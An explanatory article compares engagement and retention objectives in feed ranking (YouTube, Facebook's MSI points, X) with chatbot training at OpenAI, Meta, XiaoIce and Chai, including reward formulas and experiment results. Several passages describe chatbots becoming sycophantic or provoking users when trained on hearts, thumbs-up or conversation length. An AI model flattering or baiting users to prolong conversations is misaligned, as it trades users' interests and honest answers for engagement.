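# Engagement and retention objectives in chatbots compared with feed ranking

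## What a feed optimizes and what a chatbot optimizes

A social media feed is the stream of posts that an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X shows each user. Software called a recommender system chooses and orders the posts. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing.

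Companies that run feeds and chatbots record what their users do and use some of that data to shape the software. To do this, engineers write an objective function, a formula that scores every possible output, so that a computer can look for outputs with high scores.

### What companies count

*Engagement* means single actions a user takes on a post or a reply, such as clicking, liking, commenting or sending a chatbot another message. *Retention* is whether the user comes back later. If 100 people first use an app on 1 March and 20 of them use it on 31 March, its day-30 retention is 20%.

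Companies measure retention over different windows. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the chatbot company Chai Research, uses the day-30 measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, counts users as retained if they remain active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. The two retention percentages are therefore not comparable.

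*Daily active users* (DAU) is the number of people who use a product on a given day. Someone who opens an app seven times that day counts once. *Time spent* is the total number of minutes that people use the product. One measure can rise while the other falls. A chatbot that settles a tax question in one message gets less engagement from that conversation than one that needs five, but the user may well prefer to return to the first chatbot.

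Each of these numbers is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes because what it wants is hard to measure. For example, a restaurant owner might judge the cooking by how many plates come back empty, but smaller portions would raise that number without making the cooking any better.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute why platforms settle on engagement. They want advertising revenue and returning users, but they have no good way to measure what one decision about one post contributes to either. They can tell immediately, for every post, whether the user clicked. Irvine and colleagues had the same problem with chatbots. A day-30 figure takes at least thirty days to collect, during which the same group of users has to talk to the same model. The team therefore mostly used a faster measure,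 the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation.

### The feed's objective

A feed starts from a stock of posts that already exist. Facebook (2021) put that stock at more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average. In its description of the ranking, a light model first selects about 500 of them. In the main pass, the system combines several predictions for each post (will this user like it, comment on it, share it?) into one score and sorts the posts by that score. A last pass applies rules for variety, so that a user does not get one video after another. Without the subscripts for user, post and time, the score is

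score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here k is the number of kinds of action the system predicts, pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight that sets how much that action counts.

X (2026) gives the same weighted sum for its "For You" feed in the notes to a May 2026 code release. The fifteen predicted actions include liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering on a post. They also include blocking or muting the author and reporting the post, which have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke a block moves down. Some platforms predict an amount instead of a probability. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks by how long it expects the user to watch.

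Narayanan writes that the algorithms estimate these probabilities essentially by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Most of the probabilities are small, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

Platforms choose the weights, which can decide the order of posts. Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula when it released its code in 2023, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A reply then weighed 27 times as much as a like, according to figures cited in Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Suppose a user has a 1% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.02% chance of replying to it, but a 0.4% chance of liking a provocative opinion and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes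 and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.0002 = 0.0154. The opinion scores 0.004 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.031, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it.

The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the likes or reports a post has already collected. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post about a later X release, attributes the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes to confusion between the two. Rare actions need large weights to noticeably affect the sum.

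Facebook says that it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful or worth their time, and that the answers guide how it combines the predictions. Survey answers express a *stated preference*, which is what people say they want. Clicks and likes suggest a *revealed preference*, which is what their behaviour implies they want. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches cooking contests every evening has a stated preference for documentaries and a revealed preference for cooking contests. Feeds also accept direct instructions. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, clicking "Show more" on a post temporarily raises the score of that post and similar ones.

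Outsiders can often see the structure of such an objective but not the values of its weights. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 code and found 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 by default. The release does not include the values X uses in production.

### The chatbot's objective

A chatbot writes each reply from scratch, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each possible reply is. Most of the optimization therefore happens before any conversation begins.

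OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has learned from general text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system rates them according to several *reward signals*, and an update to the parameters makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

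In the usual notation, this stage searches for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ λ₁r₁(x, y) + λ₂r₂(x, y) + … + λₘrₘ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt together with the conversation so far, and y is a reply from the model π. Each r(x, y) is the reply's score from one reward signal, each λ is that signal's weight, and m is the number of signals. E is the average over the training prompts and the replies the model might give to them.

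The last term penalizes the new model for moving away from π₀, the model as it stood when this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved. To compute it, one takes replies from the new model, divides the probability of each under π by its probability under π₀, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. A larger β keeps the new model closer to π₀ and gives the rewards less influence. Engineers use this penalty because reward scores are estimates, and they become unreliable for replies unlike any that people have rated.

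Many of these scores come from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how people would rate a reply or respond to it. Similarly, an experienced bookseller who has seen which novels customers praise and which they return can guess how the next customer will like a book without asking.

Han and colleagues published the reward weights from one such experiment at Meta. They trained a version of Llama with three reward models. The first predicted how useful paid annotators would find a reply, and the second detected unsafe replies. The third predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical versions. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers raised the share of hearts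 to 10% in the third reward model's million training examples. The single sum in the formula is a simplification, because the researchers ran the three objectives as separate tasks, each with its own prompts.

Like a pᵢ in a feed, the predicted chance of a heart is the probability that a user takes one action on one piece of content. A feed computes its sum for a particular user and a particular set of posts, so a new weight changes the order as soon as the company deploys it. Chatbot training instead averages over prompts from many people and stores the result in the model's parameters. After training, the model would keep writing in the style that scored well even if the company discarded the formula.

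Replies that score well with users may be *sycophantic*, meaning that they please users at the expense of truth or of the users' interests. A friend who praises a hopeless business plan because its author looks eager is being sycophantic. OpenAI also applies the word to replies that validate doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive actions.

### Three places where user behaviour enters

Meta's experiment used the heart emoji as a reward signal in training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks the same way in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days. Such a signal affects everyone who talks to the finished model, including people who never press a button. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying,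 compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for several other factors, such as how many prompts a user sent that day, but these correlations do not establish that pleasing replies cause people to return.

User behaviour can also act as a filter at the moment of reply. Irvine and colleagues tried this on Chai's companion app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They first trained a reward model on records of past conversations. In one version of the labels, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K further messages after it; with K = 1, any answer from the user was enough. When a user then wrote something, the chatbot drafted N replies, the reward model scored them all, and the app showed only the one with the highest score:

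y* = the reply among y₁, y₂, …, y_N with the highest R(x, y)

Here R is the reward model's estimate that the reply is engaging, and N was 4 in the first tests. This procedure, called *best-of-N selection*, generates N replies and sends the one with the highest R. It doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so switching it off immediately restores the old behaviour. A chatbot is most like a feed at this step, because it briefly has a set of items to rank, the four drafts it has just written for this user.

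Readers can't tell from the term "best-of-N" alone at what stage user behaviour influenced the chatbot. Han and colleagues also drew four replies and kept the best one, but they did so during training and used that reply to update the model.

The remaining place is the *release gate*, the decision whether to give a new version to all users. Companies often base this decision on an *A/B test*, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions and compare what the groups do. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Chai's researchers first compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. They measured retention only if a filter beat the previous best, by following two groups of at least 10,000 new users each for thirty days.

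A reward model can partly replace live A/B tests. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to stop a release before any user saw it, but advised against relying on the score alone because it mainly captures a positive tone.

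A company may use user behaviour at one of these three places without using it at the others. It could train a model entirely on ratings from paid experts, then choose among several finished versions the one whose test users came back most often. User behaviour would then shape the product without being used in training. The phrase "optimized for engagement" therefore needs to be accompanied by the signal used, which of the three places it was used at, and its weight against other named aims. In Chai's basic filter, the signal was whether the user wrote back. In the version of Meta's model that leaned hardest on user feedback, it was the predicted chance of a heart, weighted at 0.3 in training alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Neither team trained a model directly on retention. Han and colleagues suggest exploring it as a signal in future, but warn that such long-term outcomes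 are much harder to predict from a single reply.

The public record of engagement ranking, including its failures, covers more than a decade, while chatbots trained or selected on similar signals are much newer. If both systems learn from what users click, like and return to, do they fail in the same way?

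## What feed ranking showed about engagement, 2012 to 2023

### From clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them. People choose what to click based on a video's title and thumbnail, before they have seen the video. Narayanan writes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that clickbait thumbnails, some sexualized, became ubiquitous. In 2012, YouTube changed the target to *watch time*, the number of minutes the system expects a user to spend on a video.

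Ranking by expected watch time instead of clicks can reverse the order of two videos. Suppose 10% of users click on "You won't believe what this dog found" and watch for half a minute on average, while 4% click on a guide to fixing a bicycle brake and watch for five minutes. The dog video ranks first by clicks, but its expected watch time is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 minutes for each user who sees the thumbnail, compared with 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 minutes for the guide.

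After YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time, clicks fell but retention rose in the longer run, according to a 2023 account by Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. Watch time was apparently the better proxy for whether people would come back. It still recorded only behaviour, however, and people sometimes regret videos they watched to the end. YouTube also had thumbs-up clicks and surveys, but its researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views because they had orders of magnitude more of them.

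Facebook took a similar step in June 2015, when it began to count how long people spent on a post. Yu and Tas explained in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) that likes, comments and shares do not always show what matters most to a user.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and people wrote fewer posts of their own. The company's data scientists never established why, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform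 a Healthier Place* that, according to internal documents, the company was also motivated by a fear that users might eventually stop visiting altogether.

The documents come from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed them to US regulators and Congress. They describe a metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Each interaction with a post earned points, and the feed favoured posts from which the system expected many points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, quotes an internal note of December 2017 that lists the points for the first half of 2018:

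| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, some of which they put at 30. The only figure for shorter comments comes from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Washington Post reporting, which puts text comments at 15 to 30 points depending on length. A comment therefore counted at least 15 times as much as a like, and often 30 times as much. Facebook then adjusted the points for closeness, multiplying them by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

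Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. A photo of a birthday cake gets 60 likes and 2 short comments, and a complaint about parking fees gets 20 likes and 8 short comments. At 1 point a like and 15 a short comment, the cake scores 60 + 2 × 15 = 90 and the complaint 20 + 8 × 15 = 140, although the cake has three times as many likes. If the comments were longer and worth 30 points each, the scores would be 120 and 260. The closeness factor can reverse the original order: if only strangers respond to the complaint and only friends respond to the cake, the complaint's score falls to 0.3 × 140 = 42 and the cake's stays at 90.

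None of these terms depends on what a comment says, so "Congratulations to you both, lovely cake" and "You people have ruined this town" get the same number of points.

Facebook set the weights in just over a month. According to Metz, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. A researcher Metz interviewed pointed out that the note does not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

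The change worked at first by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. An internal note from November 2019 describes increases over 2018 in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The results for time may differ because the first covers the whole platform and the second only the feed.

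Many users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that his site's most divisive material spread furthest. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching users. In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

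Publishers and politicians can see which posts do well, and they adjust what they write. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These explanations come from the parties themselves, which have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Facebook's spokesman also said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Still, the Polish and Spanish parties described the same incentive, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

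Part of the problem was a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system expected people further down a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high because of how strangers were likely to react. In early tests, reducing this component for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test. By her account, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so Facebook was judging the fix by its effect on the metric that had helped cause the problem.

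Facebook's engineers lowered the weight of the angry emoji from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in autumn 2020, to 0. They also cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 but left the weight of comments high, and Narayanan suspects that this gave a further advantage to posts that start arguments. The company also demoted posts it considered harmful, which removed 50% to 90% of their points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. But an average post scored a few hundred points and the highest reached a billion, so a post with a billion points would keep 100 million after the heaviest penalty, still far more than an average post.

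### Why cutting some bad posts brings users back and cutting others does not

If Facebook cared most about people coming back, it should have had a commercial reason to remove posts that made the feed worse. Cunningham explained in 2023 why this reason applied to only some of those posts.

In his view, platforms mainly want long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Observers often miss this because most ranking changes move both in the same direction. The leaked documents describe an exception. In April 2018, Facebook found that its reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries, and in these it mixed MSI with more recommended video. Short-run and long-run effects can also differ. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first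 but reduced it over a year.

Ranking by engagement nevertheless brings people back, on average. In the experiments that Cunningham knows of, users with an engagement-ranked feed typically have 1% to 9% higher long-run daily use than users with a chronological one, and they spend at least 10% more time. In an internal presentation of May 2018, a Facebook employee said that usage drops immediately when the company turns ranking off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the presentation in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The same employee thought that ranking had made it easier to add friends on the site, since people could add those they hardly cared about and rarely see their posts.

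Cunningham separates two kinds of post that companies might want to show less often. *Low-quality* posts are bad by some fairly objective standard, such as spam, scams, and headlines that exaggerate or withhold the point of the story. They are often highly engaging, but in most of Facebook's experiments, demoting them raised long-run retention. *Sensitive* posts, which contain nudity, abuse, hate speech or extreme partisanship, are often engaging too, but demoting them often lowers retention. Narayanan gives an example from early 2021, when Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable content, but users opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one.

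The cases differ in what users find out afterwards. A reader clicks on a headline about a famous actor's death and finds an article about the death of a character in a series. After enough such clicks the site seems like a waste of time, so a company that looks beyond the click has a reason to demote these headlines. Someone who enjoys a cruel joke about a rival party has already received what the post offered. The harm falls largely on other people, such as the targets of the joke or advertisers who don't want to appear beside it, and need not make the reader leave. Political falsehoods belong partly to both groups. They are low in quality, but a reader who never learns that a flattering story was false won't be disappointed by it.

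Cunningham also expresses the argument as a formula. Let e be a post's predicted engagement, q its quality and r its *retentiveness*, meaning how much seeing the post adds to the user's later return. Nobody can observe r for a single post; companies infer it from experiments. If all three are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution, the expected retentiveness is

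E[r | e, q] = [ (ρₑ − γρ_q) · e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) · q ] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the correlation between retentiveness and engagement, ρ_q the correlation between retentiveness and quality, and γ the correlation between engagement and quality. In an invented example where engaging posts tend to be lower in quality, with ρₑ = 0.3, ρ_q = 0.2 and γ = −0.3, engagement gets a weight of 0.40 and quality 0.32. A company that wanted only retention would still weight quality almost as heavily as engagement.

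The same calculation applies to sensitive posts, with sensitivity replacing q and an assumed correlation of +0.3 between sensitivity and engagement. If sensitivity's correlation with retentiveness is 0.2, its weight is (0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.91 = 0.12, so the same company would promote sensitive posts. If that correlation is zero, the weight is −0.10, and the company would demote them slightly, because their engagement overstates how much they bring people back.

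Cunningham's evidence does not settle which case is closer to the truth. He infers a positive correlation between sensitive content and retention from experiments in which demoting such content reduced retention, but his summary table lists the correlation as zero. He claims only that sensitive content has no strong negative effect on retention. Most of those experiments are internal to the companies, so outsiders cannot check them. The claim about low quality has firmer support, from both YouTube's switch and Facebook's demotions. But he cautions that if a feed already penalizes bad posts, the ones that still reach users must be unusually engaging. Engagement and quality will then seem to conflict among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts.

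### A user with inconsistent preferences

Clickbait drives people away because they learn from disappointment. By contrast, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a user who keeps scrolling despite already knowing that the next post will probably be worthless. The paper assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do.

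The user in the model has two sets of preferences. "System 1" acts on impulse, and "System 2" compares the feed with other things the user could be doing. When a post appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next post, whatever System 2 would choose.

A simplified version shows what follows. Suppose a session begins with n posts that are worth v each to System 2, and that the time one post takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. After these n posts the feed has nothing more of value to System 2, but at each step there is a probability p that impulse carries the user on to one more post. The expected number of extra posts is p/(1 − p), and the value of the session to System 2 is

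U = n(v − W) − W · p/(1 − p)

With n = 5, v = 3 and W = 1, the useful posts contribute 10. If p is 0.5, the user sees 6 posts on average and U is 9. If the feed is more compulsive, with p = 0.9, the average rises to 14 posts and U falls to 1. At p = 0.92, the average would be 16.5 posts and U would be −1.5. A user who looks ahead would then be better off never opening the app, and so deletes it.

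An engineer who watches session length sees steady progress until the user leaves the platform. The platform could also have lengthened the session by finding better material. With 8 useful posts instead of 5 and p still at 0.5, the user sees 9 posts and U rises to 15. The engineer therefore can't tell from session length alone whether longer sessions mean a happier or a less happy user.

Retention helps only partly here, because it would register the deleted app but not the earlier fall from 9 to 1, when the user kept coming back. The model's assumption that System 2 decides whether to open the app also makes retention look like a better measure than it is. People who open an app out of habit while waiting for a lift would count as satisfied returning users, though surveys might identify them.

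### What happened when researchers changed the feed

To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to compare it with another way of ordering posts, usually a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest post first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known comparison together with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left others with the normal algorithm.

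Users of the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, averaged over the three months, and they liked and commented less. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But political content rose by 15.2% on Facebook and about 5% on Instagram, and content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by 68.8%. These increases are relative, so for every 100 political posts in the normal Facebook feed, the chronological one would have about 115. One plausible reason is that Facebook's algorithm by then demoted some unreliable material, whereas ordering by time favours whoever posts most often.

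Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how far apart people stood on issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the ranking in place but reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had chosen in advance. Both results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking polarized the United States.

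Smitha Milli and colleagues instead studied which tweets Twitter's ranking selects and readers' immediate reactions to them. Their audit, whose later version is titled *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did not need Twitter's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked timeline and the first ten from a chronological one. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, which let the researchers compare each person's reactions to the two timelines.

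Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. There was no sign that the algorithm shut out opposing views, since 16% of the political tweets it showed came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline.

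The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. The algorithm's selection did slightly better over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. The gap between revealed and stated preference, measured directly here, was confined to political content, and on most topics the algorithm roughly served what people said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by those answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the reader's opponents did not decline. A variant that chose the less hostile tweet only when two were equally wanted kept users just as satisfied and reduced divisive content without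 this one-sidedness. Because each selection was made from only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement, the results are weak evidence of what a platform could do with thousands.

The audit and the Meta experiments can be reconciled, since a reader can feel angrier at an opponent just after a hostile tweet and still hold the same political attitudes three months later. Both designs are also limited, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because they change the feeds of only a few people while everyone else stays on the algorithm. A Polish party that had turned negative to win points would have stayed negative during such an experiment, and its posts would have appeared in the chronological feeds too.

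### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Two later experiments on X made the finding about attitudes less certain. In November 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a test in which a browser plugin re-ordered people's feeds as they scrolled. For some users it moved up posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and for others it moved them down. Users who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. The effect was small, but the test lasted only ten days and targeted one kind of post. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the plugin overcame an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable, by letting researchers alter a feed without the platform's consent.

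Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed the null result from Meta with a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, also run without the company's cooperation. They switched the algorithm off for some people who had been using it, as Guess and colleagues had done, and switched it on for some people who had been using the chronological feed. Switching it on moved people's political opinions to the right, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, but did not change their party affiliation or their dislike of the other side. Switching it off had no comparable effect, as in the Meta study. The direction of the shift probably reflects what X promoted in 2023 rather than a general property of engagement ranking.

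The asymmetry matters more for the older experiments. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers had suspected that first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes how people use a platform. Their data contained a mechanism for this. People on the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists it showed them, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and someone who has spent years on a ranked feed follows some of those accounts because the algorithm recommended them.

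## Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking, 2018 to 2025

Someone who opens a chatbot app for company may well want a long conversation, unlike someone with a tax question, who usually wants a short one. Conversation length can therefore look like a fair measure of a companion chatbot's quality, and several developers have said openly that they try to increase it.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

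Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in May 2014. By July 2018 it had 660 million subscribed users in five countries. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write that they designed it so that people would form long-term emotional connections with it. They measured success by *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting.

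Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot can raise its conversation-turns per session (CPS) without being good company. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" often gets another message out of the user, but few people come back to a chatbot that keeps saying it. A chatbot that gives the weather forecast in one message shortens the session but gives the user a reason to return. The team therefore averaged CPS over one to six months. They also counted active users, because people who have stopped using XiaoIce no longer have sessions to average.

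XiaoIce's average conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in August 2016, and was still 23 two years later. Conversations between humans averaged 9 in the team's study. XiaoIce's features, countries and users all changed over these years and there was no control group, so the figures don't show which change caused the rise.

Zhou and colleagues model a conversation as a series of decisions, with conversation-turns per session (CPS) as the reward. In practice, they used CPS more to guide engineering choices than to train a model, and they improved XiaoIce mostly by trial and error. They added 230 skills, from comforting people to controlling lamps, and wrote the rules for most of them by hand. They could withdraw a skill if too few people used it.

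The longest text session with XiaoIce in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the system, presents long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues list the same session among their records, and it counts as a success by their metric. But they also thought sessions this long should be prevented, and they describe a 30-minute limit that forces users to take breaks for their health. They worried that some people might become addicted or isolate themselves from others.

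### How Chai Research turned behaviour into labels

XiaoIce's developers used engagement to judge their work. Irvine and colleagues went further in 2023 and trained a model to predict it, using conversations from Chai's companion app. They worked with four measures. The main one was their quick substitute for retention, *mean conversation length*:

MCL = ( |C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ| ) / n

Here |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C, and n is the number of conversations. Three conversations of 2, 4 and 12 messages have a mean length of 6.

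The *retry rate* is the share of replies for which the user pressed a button to get a different version. For *star ratings*, the app asks users to rate about 5% of replies with one to four stars. According to Irvine and colleagues, companies often most want to improve the fourth measure, day-30 retention.

A few enormous conversations make the mean length unreliable. On 25 October 2022 the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1%, or about 530, had more than 5,000. Even in a large sample, the average jumps whenever another huge conversation is added. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the measure usable but excluded the heaviest use. If a new version of the chatbot kept someone talking for 300 messages instead of 90, that conversation would no longer be counted, and the average could fall.

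To train a reward model, the team needed millions of replies marked as engaging or not. Paying people to mark them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took the labels from what users did next. For reply i in a conversation with T replies, the basic rule is

yᵢ = 1 if T − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

Here T − i is the number of messages the user sent after reply i, and K is the required minimum.

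Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she has had a bad day at work. The chatbot asks what happened, and she explains. The second reply is a rambling story, so she asks for another version and answers that one. The third reply is that her boss was probably right, and she argues. The fourth suggests that she phone her sister, who lives nearby. She likes the idea, closes the app and makes the call. If the rambling story and its replacement count as one reply, the labels are:

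| Reply | User writes again (K = 1) | User writes at least twice more (K = 2) | User does not ask for another version | K = 1 and no other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about her day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Rambling story | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Siding with the boss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Advice to phone her sister | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With K = 1, the provocative third reply counts as engaging and the helpful fourth one does not. A single conversation proves little, since people also stop for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving, but these accidents average out over Chai's 50 million partial conversations. However, replies that settle a problem or wish the user good night consistently come just before the end more often than other replies do, so a model trained on these labels will learn to give them low scores.

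The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. The team had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The reward model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It took the last 256 tokens of a conversation as input and estimated the probability that the latest reply was engaging. The app then sent whichever of four drafts scored highest.

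Using sixteen drafts instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, but the researchers stayed with four. Every doubling of the drafts doubles the cost of running the chatbot, and waiting also puts people off. When the researchers added an artificial delay of one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

### Longer conversations and returning users at Chai

The filter worked better the more examples the reward model had learned from. Irvine and colleagues tried between 62,000 and 24 million examples and fitted the line

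gain in conversation length (%) = 11.4 · log₁₀(number of examples) − 50.3

This gives about 7% for 100,000 examples, 18% for a million and 30% for ten million, so each further gain of about 11 points takes ten times as much data. A company that pays people for labels would soon find this too expensive, but Chai got its labels free from an app with millions of users. The best result in this series was about 50%, but roughly 14 points of that came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model took as input, not from the extra data.

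The most informative experiment ran for thirty days and compared three reward models against a baseline with no filter. The first predicted whether the user would write again, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and the third whether both would happen.

| Prediction used by the filter | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
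| User writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. A filter that chose replies users would accept barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%, twice as much as the first filter. The margins of error, about 4.5 percentage points each way, are too small to explain the difference. Chai normally ran month-long tests only on filters that had set a new record for conversation length, so it might never have run one on the second filter.

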